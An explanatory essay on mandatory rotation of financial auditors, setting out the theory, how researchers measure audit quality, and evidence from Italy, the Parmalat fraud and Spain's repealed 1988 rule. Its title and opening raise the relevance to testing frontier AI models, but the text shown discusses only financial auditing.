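# Mandatory rotation of auditors, and whether it suits the testing of frontier AI models

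## What a rotation rule requires and what it is meant to fix

Mandatory auditor rotation is a legal limit on how long one auditor may examine the same company's accounts. When the limit is reached, the company must appoint a different auditor, even if it is satisfied with the current one. Supporters expect a new auditor to be harder to win over and quicker to notice things the old one had stopped seeing. Opponents answer that a new auditor will miss things because it knows very little about the company. Legislators have repeatedly changed their minds about rotation since the 1970s. The same question now applies to the few organisations that can competently test frontier AI models, the most capable systems in development. Most of the evidence, however, comes from financial auditing.

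### Audits and who pays for them

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or falsehoods big enough to mislead a reader. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, points out that executives prepare the same figures that are supposed to keep them in check, so shareholders and lenders have reason to discount those figures. A review by an independent expert makes the figures more valuable to them. Companies will pay for an audit even when nobody compels them to. In 1926, before American law required audits, demand for them depended on factors such as how much a company had borrowed and how many of its shares were held outside management.

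The law now requires most large companies to be audited. *Measures for enhancing auditor independence* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2024) describes the system in Spain, for example, where every listed company, bank and insurer needs an audit, as does any medium-sized or large corporation. The board of directors hires the auditor, on the advice of an audit committee if there is one, and the company pays the fee.

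The auditor's customer is the company being audited, not the people who rely on the audit. This hardly matters when the company is healthy, because it wants a strict auditor whose report a bank will trust. But a company in financial trouble, Arruñada observes, would like "a dependent auditor who is perceived by third parties as being independent", because a flattering report lets it borrow on better terms or delay a difficult conversation with existing lenders. If the auditor won't write such a report, the company can hire another one the next year.

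The international ethics code for accountants identifies five types of threat, which Quick and colleagues summarise. A self-interest threat arises when money or some other stake sways the auditor's judgement. A self-review threat arises when auditors have to assess earlier work by themselves or their colleagues. The advocacy threat is that the auditor becomes the client's champion, and the intimidation threat is that the auditor is put under pressure. Rotation rules mainly address the familiarity threat, which is that a long or close relationship can leave the auditor too trusting of the client or too sympathetic to it. The code also requires auditors to be independent both in their state of mind and in how the relationship looks to an informed outsider. A rotation rule could make auditors look more independent without changing their state of mind, and some of the research below can detect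 only changes in appearance.

### What the rules require

Under firm rotation, a company must replace its audit firm after a set number of years. Partner rotation is milder: the firm may stay, but the individual who leads the audit must hand over to a colleague. Since 2002, American law has required this of the lead partner and the reviewing partner every five years. Under compulsory re-tendering, the company must invite competing bids but may reappoint its current firm. In 2020, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended a soft version of this rule, under which a company would hold a public tender every ten years or explain why it had not.

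Tenure is the number of consecutive years an auditor has served the same client. Arruñada notes that audit contracts are annual, yet estimates from around 1990 put average tenure at European companies at 30 to 40 years. A ten-year limit would cut those averages by two thirds or more.

Rotation also needs a cooling-off period, the time a departing auditor must stay away before returning to the client. Without one, two firms could take turns, each being lenient with the other because it expects to get the client back. In Portugal, a rotated partner may return after three years, and until early 2022 the law let a rotated firm return after four. The term also refers to the wait that some rules impose before an auditor may take a job at a former client.

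Countries disagree about rotation rules. In *Auditor tenure and rotation*, Lennox (2014) listed twelve that imposed firm rotation on every type of listed company, many more that imposed it only on banks, insurers or state bodies, and several others that had adopted the rule and dropped it. Lennox found the official reasons for dropping it unconvincing. Singapore, for example, suspended rotation for its local banks in 2008 because changing auditors during a financial crisis would cost too much, but did not explain why audit quality had become less important in a crisis, when companies fail and bad audits come to light.

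### Discovering a problem and reporting it

The definition of audit quality that most research uses comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, who in 1981 described it as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report that breach. Montenegro, Meira and Silva (2023), in *The investors' prospects on mandatory auditor rotation*, match the two halves to two qualities of the auditor. Competence governs the chance of discovery. Independence governs what the auditor does about a discovery. Written out:

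quality = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Tenure may raise the first factor and lower the second, and that is the whole dispute.

Because the factors multiply, the effect of long service on quality depends on the proportional change in each. Suppose, with invented figures, that long service raises the chance of discovery from 60 to 80 per cent and lowers the chance of reporting from 90 to 60 per cent. Quality then falls from 54 to 48 per cent, and rotation would have helped. If the chance of reporting falls only to 75 per cent, quality rises to 60 per cent, and rotation would have done harm. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which case is real.

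The formula is a little too simple. Arruñada remarks that the two factors are not fully separate, since an auditor who does not want to report a problem may avoid looking for it. Long familiarity with a client may also make an auditor less likely to notice problems, as well as less willing to report them, in which case discovery stops improving after some years and may get worse.

### The case for rotation

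Lennox illustrates the financial argument with a simple example. An auditor earns a profit of $10 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for ten more years, so it could lose $100 if it falls out with management. A rule that forces the auditor out in five years cuts the potential loss to $50, which gives the auditor less reason to please management. By the same arithmetic, this incentive weakens every year, and in the final year the auditor has almost no future profit from the client to lose.

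The familiarity argument is that years of pleasant dealings with the same finance department build trust and make its explanations easy to accept, even for an auditor indifferent to fees. Lennox adds that juniors and managers do much of the audit work and form attachments too. This favours rotating firms over rotating partners, because replacing only the partner leaves those attachments in place.

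Rotation is also meant to bring a fresh look at the accounts. An audit team tends to repeat last year's tests, so it will probably miss any problem those tests missed before. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) records the old argument that an outsider is also freer to say what it has found. A new partner inside the same firm who objects to an accounting treatment is accusing a colleague and exposing the employer to blame, whereas a rival firm can object without doing either.

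A final argument for rotation is that it gives departing auditors a reason to do their last year's work well, because they know a successor will soon go through the same files. Some evidence from China supports this, though it concerns partners rather than firms. Montenegro and colleagues cite work there which found that auditors demanded more corrections to the accounts in both the outgoing partner's final year and the incoming partner's first. However, Florio cites a study in which partners close to rotation shifted their effort away from planning and testing.

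Regulators, especially the European Commission, have also hoped that rotation would increase competition. Forced changes put more contracts up for bidding and might create some openings for firms outside the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which audit most large listed companies). Lennox doubts that this would improve audits, since firms competing on price may do less testing. A large company forced to leave one Big Four firm may also well switch to another.

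### The case against

Arruñada and Paz-Ares (1997) made an early and influential case against mandatory rotation in *Mandatory Rotation of Company Auditors*, while a rotation rule was under discussion at European level. They argued that such a rule raises the cost and price of audits, because it destroys "specific assets" and distorts competition, and that it very plausibly lowers audit quality too.

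A specific asset is a resource worth more in its present use than in any other. An auditor's main specific asset is knowledge of the client, such as how the company's systems fit together, which subsidiary is always late, and whose estimates tend to be optimistic. Very little of this knowledge helps with the next client, and some of it is hard to pass to a successor. Arruñada distinguishes hard information, which a court could check, from soft information, which the auditor can observe but not prove. The auditor can hand over hard information in a file, but soft information, such as a sense of which managers to believe, is mostly lost when the auditor leaves.

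The successor therefore works extra hours in its first years and misses problems while it is still learning about the company. The company pays to run the tender and for the time its staff spend teaching the new auditor. *Competition in the Audit Market* estimates that mandatory rotation could raise American audit fees by $0.75 billion to $1.3 billion a year, or roughly 7 to 12 per cent of the $11 billion in total fees for public companies in 2010. The price of the first audit can hide some of these costs, because audit firms sometimes engage in lowballing, which means pricing the first audits below cost to win a client and expecting to recover the loss later. A rotation rule makes first years more frequent and limits the time a firm has to recover that loss.

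Lennox adds a subtler drawback. An auditor who must leave in five years has less time to benefit from understanding a complicated business than one who expects to stay for decades, and so may put less effort into it. The same shortened horizon made the auditor braver in the $10 example, so supporters of rotation cannot claim that benefit and dismiss this drawback.

Arruñada and Paz-Ares argue that rotation can make auditors less independent, at least in firms with many clients. In a later article, Arruñada explains why. An auditor with a single client has a reason to give way, because it could otherwise lose that client's fees. If an auditor with a hundred clients gives way to one, it protects that client's fees but risks its income from the other ninety-nine, which are paying for its reputation and will leave or demand lower fees if a scandal damages it. The future income at stake therefore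 gives the auditor a reason to behave well, and rotation weakens that incentive by reducing the income it can expect from its clients.

This is a good argument, but it proves less than it seems to. If every relationship in Lennox's example were half as long, the firm with a hundred clients could gain $50 instead of $100 by giving way, and could lose $4,950 instead of $9,900, so the ratio would be the same. Rotation would, however, make anything it leaves unchanged matter more relative to fees. That includes lawsuits and fines, which favour honesty, but also the money an auditor can save by skimping on the work, which works against it.

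Some evidence supports the idea of a reputational bond. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how auditors treated their larger clients, whose fees they would miss most. Among companies in possible distress, the larger clients were more likely to get a public warning about their survival, the reverse of what simple fear of losing income would predict. But Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron even though it had many other clients to lose.

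Rotation may also fail to make auditors more sceptical. The CFO's *Mandatory audit rotation big threat to scepticism, say academics* describes an experiment with 226 American students in which the benefit of a sceptical mindset disappeared, and even reversed, when the auditors rotated. The students had no careers or clients to protect, so the experiment suggests a psychological risk but shows little about how working auditors would behave.

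### How researchers measure an audit

Nobody can observe DeAngelo's probability directly, because the published opinion looks the same whether nothing was wrong or the auditor missed a problem. Researchers use substitute measures instead. DeFond and Zhang (2014) complain in *A review of archival auditing research* that there are many of these and little guidance on how to choose among them.

Abnormal accruals are the commonest in studies of rotation. Reported profit differs from cash received because accountants record sales before the customer pays, spread the cost of a machine over its life and guess at bad debts. These adjustments are accruals, and a manager who wants a better year can lean on them. A typical statistical model predicts a company's accruals from things like the change in its sales and the amount of plant and equipment it owns:

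accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (plant and equipment) + residual

The researcher estimates a, b and c from comparable companies and calls the residual abnormal. A large residual is a sign that the accounts may have been manipulated and that the auditor let them pass. But a company that grows very fast, or buys a competitor, can have a large residual and honest books, and a fraud outside the accruals may not affect the residual at all. A more basic problem, which DeFond and Zhang stress, is that audit quality is hard to separate from the quality of the company's own reporting, since an honest finance director produces small residuals even when the auditor is careless.

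A going-concern opinion is the auditor's public warning that a company may not survive the coming year. The auditor decides whether to issue it, and the client does not want it, so it comes close to measuring the reporting half of DeAngelo's definition. However, it is informative only about companies in trouble, which are a minority. More warnings also do not always mean better auditing. Arruñada describes the "defensive" auditor who attaches reservations to a sound company's accounts for fear of a lawsuit. That auditor would look tough in a simple count of warnings. A fairer test compares the warnings with what later happened to the companies, and allows for those that failed because of the warning.

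Restatements are corrections that a company makes to accounts it has already published. A restatement shows that the accounts were wrong and that the auditor missed the error, but errors that nobody discovers go uncounted. Restatements can also mislead research on rotation, because a rise just after a change of auditor can mean that the new auditor is finding the old one's mistakes, which is what supporters of the rule hope for. Researchers therefore have to separate the year in which the error entered the accounts from the year in which somebody found it. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) uses the time between error and discovery as its measure of quality.

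One measure of how much investors trust reported earnings is how far a company's share price rises when it announces a profit one dollar higher than expected. The rise also depends on the company's risk and prospects, and investors can be wrong about auditors. A related method tracks share prices when a rotation rule becomes more or less likely, or takes effect, and the results conflict. Montenegro and colleagues cite an American study in which prices fell on news that made firm rotation more likely, but in their own Portuguese sample, covering 2009 to 2020, companies subject to firm rotation did better on the stock market.

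Given how these studies measure audit quality, it is not surprising that they disagree. Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation of firms or partners, of which 92 dealt mainly with audit quality. Of those 92, 32 found that rotation improved quality, 29 found that it damaged quality, 22 found no real effect, and nine found different results for firm and partner rotation. Montenegro and colleagues reviewed a smaller set of studies on firm rotation and concluded that most do not support the idea that it improves audits.

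### Why voluntary changes mislead

Much of the disagreement stems from where the data were collected. Of the 80 studies in Florio's review that looked at firm rotation alone, 52 came from countries that had never required it, and 26 of the 80 were American. With no forced changes to observe, most of these researchers compared companies that had kept their auditor for a long time with companies that had recently changed. The companies with long-standing auditors generally had better accounts and less fraud, a finding that opponents of rotation have emphasized.

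Companies do not change auditors at random, though. According to figures Arruñada collected, about 1 per cent of large companies and 6 per cent of small ones in the United States change auditors each year. Something has usually happened at the companies that do, and Montenegro and colleagues mention disagreements with the auditor, financial distress and declining performance. Such a company would probably have worse accounts the next year under any auditor, so a study that attributes the decline to the new auditor will overstate the harm from rotation. Studies of long tenure have a similar problem. Stable, well-run companies have little reason to dismiss their auditors, so their good accounts and long auditor tenure may both result from good management.

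Voluntary changes can also understate the cost of forced ones. A company that chooses when to change auditors can do so when the old auditor's knowledge has lost much of its value, say after a merger. A statutory deadline applies regardless, and will sometimes fall in the middle of a difficult acquisition.

Even evidence that seems to favour the fresh look has this problem. *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* (Black, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) studied misstatements that led to action by the US securities regulator between 1982 and 2012, and found that misconduct was more likely to end just after a company announced a change of auditor. The new auditor may have caught it, or the old auditor may have suspected something and resigned, with the scheme already failing.

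Researchers can avoid the selection problem by running experiments in which they assign rotation themselves. Florio notes that the few experiments on audit-firm rotation did not find the damage that the tenure studies imply, but the experimental setting is artificial. Several American researchers have instead studied the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find a new auditor. That removes the client's choice, but after Enron everyone was suspicious of Andersen's former clients, and their new auditors had unusual reasons to search hard for problems. Only a law imposes a routine rotation deadline on ordinary companies. Such laws tend to cover every listed company in a country at once, which leaves researchers few unaffected companies in that country for comparison.

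## Italy: a nine-year limit since 1975

Much of what researchers know about routine changes of audit firm required by law comes from Italy. Florio notes that the Czech Republic, Greece and Spain each adopted firm rotation briefly and then dropped it. Italy adopted it by presidential decree in 1975 and has kept it.

### The rule and its amendments

Only the largest listed companies had to comply at first, and the rule did not cover the whole stock exchange until the mid-1980s. A company appointed its audit firm for three years and had to keep it for the whole term. It could renew the appointment twice, but after nine years it had to choose another firm. Companies could change auditors after three or six years, but Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that the large majority of listed companies kept the same auditor for the full nine years.

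In 2006, after the accounting scandals at Enron and the Italian dairy group Parmalat, Italy replaced the three renewable terms with a single nine-year appointment. It also required the partner leading the audit to hand over after six years, a limit that rose to seven in 2013. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, call this a dual regime because it rotates both firms and partners. EU limits on tenure have also applied since 2016.

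Italian auditors work under different pressures from American ones. Investors are less likely to sue them. On an index of litigation risk that Cameran and colleagues quote, Italy scores 6.22 and the United States 15, although France and Germany also score 6.22. Most listed Italian companies have a single shareholder with more than half the votes. The law also bars auditors from selling many other services to their listed clients, so an Italian auditor that loses a client mainly loses the audit fee.

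### What a forced change costs

In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio tested whether departing auditors put in less effort in their final year, whether clients pay more and whether new auditors do worse work. They used proprietary data on Italian listed companies with Big Four auditors, including the hours the auditors worked. Without the hours, a researcher can't tell whether a low fee reflects a lower rate or less work.

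Departing auditors maintained their effort in their final year and the quality of the accounts did not fall, but their fees were 7 per cent above normal. Cameran and colleagues suspect opportunism, since an auditor that has to leave anyway has no reason to keep its price attractive. Horton and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that effort rose before the change of auditor, in which case some of the higher fee paid for extra work.

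In their first year, the new auditors worked 17 per cent more hours than normal and charged 16 per cent less. If a normal audit takes 1,000 hours and costs €100,000, a new firm's first audit would take 1,170 hours and cost €84,000, so the price of an hour would fall from €100 to about €72. This looks like lowballing, and the new auditors more than recovered the discount by charging above-normal fees in later years. In this example, a surcharge of 2.3 per cent in each of the next seven years would recover the €16,000. An auditor in Italy could plan on this because it would probably keep the client for nine years.

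Price competition of this kind is a little surprising, since an antitrust investigation in 2000 had found evidence that the big Italian audit firms colluded over fees. But Corbella, Florio and colleagues (2015), in *Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality*, also found that companies with a Big Four auditor paid lower total fees after rotation. Companies with a smaller auditor paid about the same as before. The team collected public data by hand for 1,583 company-years (one company in one year) between 1998 and 2011. The two teams disagree about whether clients pay for the lower fees later, and neither counted the company's own costs of changing auditor.

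Cameran and colleagues found that, despite the added expense, the quality of audited profits was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. The extra hours evidently did not make up for what the new auditors did not yet know. The damage depends on how often companies have to change auditors. Under a nine-year limit, a third of all audits fall within an auditor's first three years, compared with a tenth if auditors stayed for thirty years, as many in Europe did around 1990.

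*The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, Zanella's summary of this research for Bocconi University, reports a warning that the harm could be greater in markets with larger companies, such as the United States. Italy's audit market has adapted to rotation, but an American rule might force audit firms to reorganise.

Disciplinary records also suggest that audits are weak in an auditor's early years with a client. Consob, the Italian securities regulator, inspects audits and suspends partners it suspects of not applying auditing standards properly. According to Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 58 per cent of these suspensions between 1992 and 2004 concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. Those years made up only 39 per cent of the company-years in their own sample, which would mean that new auditors received about twice as many suspensions per audit as established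 ones. The comparison is rough, because the two percentages come from different sets of companies, but it has the advantage of not depending on accruals.

### The last three years

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied when in the nine-year period auditors are strictest. Their sample has 1,184 company-years between 1985 and 2004, from 171 non-financial companies listed in Milan. All the companies used large international audit firms and went through a forced change of auditor. The sample ends in 2004 because Italian listed companies adopted international accounting standards in 2005.

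Each industry had too few companies for the usual regression, so they used a simpler measure of abnormal accruals. It assumes that working capital (roughly, stock and unpaid customer bills, less unpaid supplier bills) should grow in line with sales:

abnormal accruals = working capital this year − (working capital last year ÷ sales last year) × sales this year

Suppose a company's sales rise from €100 million to €110 million, and its working capital last year was €20 million. The formula predicts working capital of €22 million this year. If the company reports €25 million, it has €3 million of abnormal accruals, or 2.7 per cent of sales. A positive figure suggests that managers have made profit look better than it was. A negative figure suggests that they have been cautious, which accountants call conservatism and the researchers took as a sign of a strict auditor.

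By this measure auditors were strictest in the third term. Abnormal accruals were on average 1.2 per cent of sales lower than in the first term, so a company with sales of €100 million would have reported roughly €1.2 million less profit. Companies also recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Share prices moved more closely with reported profits, which suggests that investors trusted those profits more.

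Cameran and colleagues attribute this to the renewals. At the profit of $10 a year in Lennox's example, an auditor stands to earn $60 over six more years at the first renewal, and $30 over three more years at the second. In the third term, the auditor can no longer win a renewal by pleasing management, and a competitor will soon review its files.

Supporters of rotation can fairly cite this result. Auditors became stricter once the law ruled out their reappointment, and making them stricter is a large part of the rule's purpose.

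Opponents of rotation can claim this result just as fairly. The auditor also knows the company best in years seven to nine, and the law then replaces it with one that is only starting to learn about the company. If long service bred too much trust, the third term should have been the worst of the three, but it was the best. Horton and colleagues point out that these data cannot separate the two explanations. In the example above, the money at stake falls from one term to the next while the auditor's knowledge builds up, so both explanations predict that auditors will gradually get stricter.

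The same three researchers had earlier concluded against rotation. In *Auditor tenure and auditor change*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2009) found that audit quality in Italy tended to improve with tenure. Voluntary changes of auditor tended to improve it further, while forced changes tended to damage it. The selection problem may account for part of that difference.

If the renewals are the problem, a single long appointment with no renewal is a more direct solution than a limit on tenure, because it would remove the temptation from the first day. Italy moved to this system in 2006. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta expected it to improve the early years of an appointment, but there is little sign that new auditors became stricter. Horton and colleagues looked at the direction of abnormal accruals and found that a change of firm went with less inflated profits up to 2005, and that this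 effect reversed from 2006. International accounting standards and the financial crisis arrived in the same period, so the reform may not have caused the reversal.

### Changing the firm or only the partner

The 2006 reform created a useful comparison. Some companies now had to accept a new partner from the same audit firm, while others had to accept a new firm and therefore a new partner as well. Horton and colleagues studied 1,100 company-years from 227 companies between 2006 and 2012. There were 74 forced changes of partner alone and 76 forced changes of firm. Simplified, their model is:

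abnormal accruals = a + b × (new partner) + c × (new firm) + other factors

The effect of changing only the audit partner is b, and the effect of changing the audit firm is b plus c, so c is the additional effect of changing the firm. The researchers used the absolute size of abnormal accruals because, in their view, accounts can mislead in either direction. They also ran the model with two other measures of manipulation, one of which covers only revenue.

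Abnormal working capital fell by 36 per cent of its average level in the year a new partner arrived, and the other two measures fell by 26 per cent. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement on two of the measures and made the third significantly worse. The results were similar when the researchers compared each year of change only with the year before it, except that a new firm no longer made the third measure worse.

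Investors seemed to agree that a new partner helped, since share prices followed reported profits more closely in years with a new one. A change of firm reduced that benefit. But this result is fragile, because it disappeared in the comparison with the year before.

Horton and colleagues also found no last-term effect under the post-2006 rules, meaning no improvement in the final year before a forced change of firm. They did find some improvement for the years up to 2005, which fits the earlier result.

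The partner findings have two possible explanations, which lead to opposite policies. A new partner may bring a fresh look with little loss of knowledge, because the team and its files stay in place, whereas a new firm brings the same fresh look without that knowledge. In that case, Italy could drop firm rotation and keep the benefit. Alternatively, partner rotation may work only because a rival firm will eventually take over. A new partner who finds an old mistake might prefer to leave it alone, to protect the firm, unless outsiders are going to find it in a few years anyway. Italy has never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so its data cannot show which explanation is right, though American research that found little benefit from partner rotation alone gives some support to the second.

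The results may also depend on the size of the audit firm. Using two measures of manipulated profits, Corbella and colleagues found that accounts improved after a change of firm among clients of smaller auditors, but not among Big Four clients. Arruñada's argument about reputation may explain this, since a firm with few clients has less to lose in a scandal, so ending the relationship does more good. However, smaller firms audited only about 14 per cent of the company-years in Horton's sample. If their share was similar here, the improvement applies to a small part of the market.

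Italy's seven-year limit for partners also fits badly with its nine-year limit for firms. If one partner serves the full seven years, the next has only two. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality at companies whose partner had the shorter of the two stints. They reason that such a partner benefits little from learning the business, inherits only part of what the previous partner knew, and faces too little checking by the next one.

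This finding seems to weaken the argument that fear of embarrassment keeps departing auditors careful. If that argument were right, a partner whose short stint comes second should be especially careful, because a rival firm will open that partner's files next. But an audit firm can split the nine years into five and four rather than seven and two, and firms that do not plan ahead may do weaker audits for other reasons.

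### Why the Italian results differ

These researchers studied overlapping sets of companies on one small stock exchange and still disagree, partly because they mean different things by a good audit. If a company's abnormal accruals went from minus 1 per cent of sales to minus 3 per cent, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta would count that as an improvement, because the accounts have become more conservative. Horton and colleagues, in their main tests, would count it as a deterioration, because the accounts have moved further from what the model predicts. The difference matters in practice because, when Cameran's team measured tenure year by year, the effect came mainly from companies whose abnormal accruals were already negative.

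The studies also compare different years. Horton's team looked at the year of the change. The fee study compared the first three years with the six that follow, and the last-term study compared years seven to nine with years one to three. A new auditor that was strict in its first year and relaxed in the next two could look good in the first study and bad in the other two. The samples also differ. A study limited to the largest audit firms cannot detect an effect that exists only among smaller ones, and results from before 2005 reflect different accounting standards and renewable terms.

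The finding that audits are weaker in a new auditor's first three years deserves the most weight, because the fee study, the last-term study and the disciplinary records all support it. Horton's team did not find worse accounts in the year of a forced change, so the weakness is probably modest.

Because the rule covered every listed company, researchers could not compare companies that had to rotate auditors with companies that did not, which is the comparison a legislator would want. No auditor in these samples could lawfully stay past year nine, so the Italian data also cannot show whether auditors would remain as good after that point as they were just before it. An argument against the rule based on auditors' weak early years has to assume that they would.

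### Parmalat: dividing the work

A company can obey a rotation rule and still keep its old auditor for the work that matters most. Parmalat, a dairy group from the Parma area, had more than 200 companies in about 50 countries when it collapsed in December 2003. The fraud reportedly hid nearly $10 billion of debt and overstated the group's net assets by $16.4 billion. These figures come from Kaplan (2009), *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation*, a US judge's opinion in a case investors brought against the auditors and others. The opinion outlines the investors' allegations, including an invented sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to Cuba, when the real contract was for 7,000 to 8,000 tons a year.

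Grant Thornton had been Parmalat's principal auditor since 1990, so its nine years ended in 1999 and Deloitte took over. Ferrarini and Giudici (2005), in *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement*, set out allegations that two Grant Thornton partners knew about the fraud and worried that Deloitte would find it. The partners allegedly suggested creating a Cayman Islands company, Bonlat, to take over the fictitious assets of Parmalat's other offshore companies. Grant Thornton allegedly established Bonlat, and it continued as the company's auditor. The law required Parmalat to change its principal auditor but did not stop it from leaving a subsidiary with the outgoing firm.

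The two partners had also worked on Parmalat's companies at another audit firm before they joined Grant Thornton in 1995, and the limit on a firm's tenure did not count those years.

Bonlat soon became the most important company in the group to audit properly, because it supposedly held all of Parmalat's €3.95 billion in cash. According to The CFO's *Parmalat*, Grant Thornton still audited up to 49 per cent of the group's assets. Deloitte had replaced Grant Thornton and was supposed to bring a fresh look, but its opinion on the group accounts relied on Grant Thornton's work on Bonlat for the cash.

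Some people have nevertheless seen Parmalat as a success for rotation. A supporter quoted in The CFO's *Whose turn next?* (2004) based this argument on a wrong date, saying that Deloitte took over in June 2003, needed time to understand the company, and then raised the doubts that helped to expose the fraud. Deloitte had been the group's auditor since 1999. It did raise doubts in the autumn of 2003, when it said it could not vouch for the value of Epicurum, an investment fund that Parmalat carried in its books at €497 million. By then a few analysts had been asking for almost a year why a company with so much cash kept borrowing, and Consob was pressing Deloitte for answers.

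Deloitte may have had suspicions much earlier. Nisse (2005), in *Deloitte 'bowed to pressure to stop Parmalat whistleblower'*, reported that the firm appeared to have silenced one of its auditors, who had been asking difficult questions up to 33 months before Parmalat's collapse. The investors alleged that Deloitte either discovered the fraud or recklessly ignored it. If so, the new auditor failed to report the fraud, even though new auditors are supposed to be better at reporting.

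The fraud came to light when Consob told Grant Thornton to check Bonlat's bank account, and Bank of America replied that the document confirming the account's existence was forged. An independent auditor at Bonlat might well have checked with the bank years earlier.

The case still offers supporters of rotation some evidence. If the allegations are right, the people running the fraud rebuilt its offshore structure because a new auditor was coming, which they would hardly have done if they had thought the change a formality. They seem to have feared the rule, although it was easy to get around.

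A stricter rule could require the old auditor to leave every company in a group when the limit is reached. That would have removed Grant Thornton from Bonlat or, more likely, discouraged anyone from creating Bonlat. It would also make each change more disruptive, because the group would lose all its auditors' knowledge at once, including what they knew about subsidiaries where nothing was wrong. A less disruptive rule would let the old firm keep minor subsidiaries but require the new principal auditor to check for itself any balance large enough to matter to the group, starting with cash.

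## Spain: a rule repealed before it forced any change

In 1988 Spain passed a nine-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same company. It repealed the limit in 1995, before any firm had reached it. Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues (2007) reconstructed the episode in *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain* from parliamentary records, financial newspapers and documents of the auditors' associations, and found that the rule never obliged a company to change its auditor. Opponents of rotation have nevertheless often cited Spain as a country that tried the rule and gave it up.

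### The 1988 law and its repeal

Few Spanish companies needed an audit before 1988. Members of the main auditors' association carried out 384 audits in 1985, all voluntary. Spain joined the European Economic Community in 1986, and new laws in 1988 and 1989 made audits compulsory for medium-sized and large companies. By 1991 the official register listed 16,492 compulsory audits, so the market Spain was regulating was almost entirely new.

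Under the 1988 Audit Law, a company appointed its audit firm for between three and nine years. It then had to choose another firm and could not reappoint the old one for three years. The governing Socialist party used its majority to pass the rule despite opposition. The conservative Partido Popular wanted rotation every three years, and the president of the leading auditors' association agreed. The Catalan party Convergència i Unió (CiU) opposed compulsory rotation altogether.

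Many companies being audited for the first time signed contracts for only three years. Under a strict reading of the law, they would have had to change firms when those contracts ended. Auditors asked the state regulator, ICAC, whether a company could extend its contract, and in January 1991 ICAC replied that it could, up to nine years in total. That put off the first forced changes until 1997. In 1993, 35 listed companies changed auditor, more than twice as many as in the year before or the year after, but all of them could have kept their existing auditors.

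Auditors had good reason to dislike the rule. In 1995, 42 per cent of Spanish audit firms had only one client, and rotation would have left each of them without a client until it found another.

By then the Socialists had lost their majority and needed CiU's votes. CiU proposed dropping rotation during the Senate debate on a bill about limited liability companies. According to the newspaper *Expansión*, the Socialists agreed in order to win CiU's support for a law on employee-owned companies. A CiU representative later said that pressure from auditors had strongly influenced the proposal. The lower house approved the bill in March 1995, and no party objected to the repeal. Companies could now reappoint the same firm every year without limit.

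The repeal came just after a series of financial scandals. ICAC had fined Price Waterhouse 127 million pesetas (about €763,000) over its work for the bank Banesto. ICAC's president publicly opposed the repeal, though only in a personal capacity. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that Parliament had considered how rotation was working in Spain or what investors thought of it.

### How Spain became evidence against rotation

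After Enron collapsed, several governments considered firm rotation, and the accounting profession argued against it. In March 2002 the head of the American accountants' institute told a congressional committee that Greece and Spain had dropped the rule "after determining that the concept did not achieve public policy goals". PricewaterhouseCoopers also cited Spain's withdrawal of the rule as an argument against rotation. In January 2003 a British government review went further, reporting that rotation in Spain had weakened the incentive to improve audits and increased the number of first-time audits. But the Spanish rule had not yet forced anyone to change auditor, so it is hard to see how it could have increased first-time audits.

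The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates policy questions for Congress, asked the Spanish securities regulator why Spain had repealed the rule. A director at the regulator replied that the rule had already achieved its main aim of increasing competition, and that listed companies were spending too much on training new audit teams. Neither effect can have come from forced changes of auditor. Companies that switched voluntarily would have had training costs, and the thousands of companies buying their first audit would have given audit firms plenty of new business to compete for.

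Some of the claims about Spain rest on the work of Arruñada and Paz-Ares, which the English accountants' institute and the European accountants' federation both cited as evidence that rotation had harmful effects. But Arruñada and Paz-Ares used mathematical models and computer simulations, not data from Spanish audits. Their argument about the possible effects of rotation is serious, but it cannot show what happened in Spain. The English institute also cited a Bocconi University survey as evidence against rotation, although 69 per cent of the managers surveyed approved of the Italian rule and only 14 per cent viewed it negatively.

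Meanwhile the Spanish government was trying to bring rotation back. The brokerage firm Gescartera had failed with €87 million unaccounted for, after Deloitte had given its accounts a clean report. In May 2002 the government proposed that listed companies could keep the same audit firm for at most 12 years. Auditors objected, CiU negotiated again, and Parliament required only the partner and audit team to rotate, every seven years. Ten years later, Spain opposed even a 25-year limit on audit firms when the European Parliament debated one (Ewelt-Knauer, Gold and Pott, 2012, *What do we know about mandatory audit firm rotation?*).

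Florio, writing in 2024, still lists Spain among the countries that briefly had firm rotation, although the law was repealed before it made any company change auditors. The repeal shows why such a rule is politically fragile. Auditors knew years in advance that they would lose clients and lobbied against it, while investors could not yet have seen any benefit worth defending. The repeal is not evidence of whether rotation works.

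### Did expecting a change make auditors stricter?

A limit on tenure could affect auditors long before they reach it. Suppose, as in Lennox's example, that a Spanish audit firm took on a client in 1990 and earned a profit of $10 a year. Under the 1988 law its last audit would have been for 1998, so after signing the 1993 accounts it had $50 of future profit to protect. Once Parliament removed the limit, the firm could expect to stay for at least ten more years, and so had at least $100 to protect. If fear of losing fees keeps auditors quiet, they should have been more willing to criticise clients before 1995 than after.

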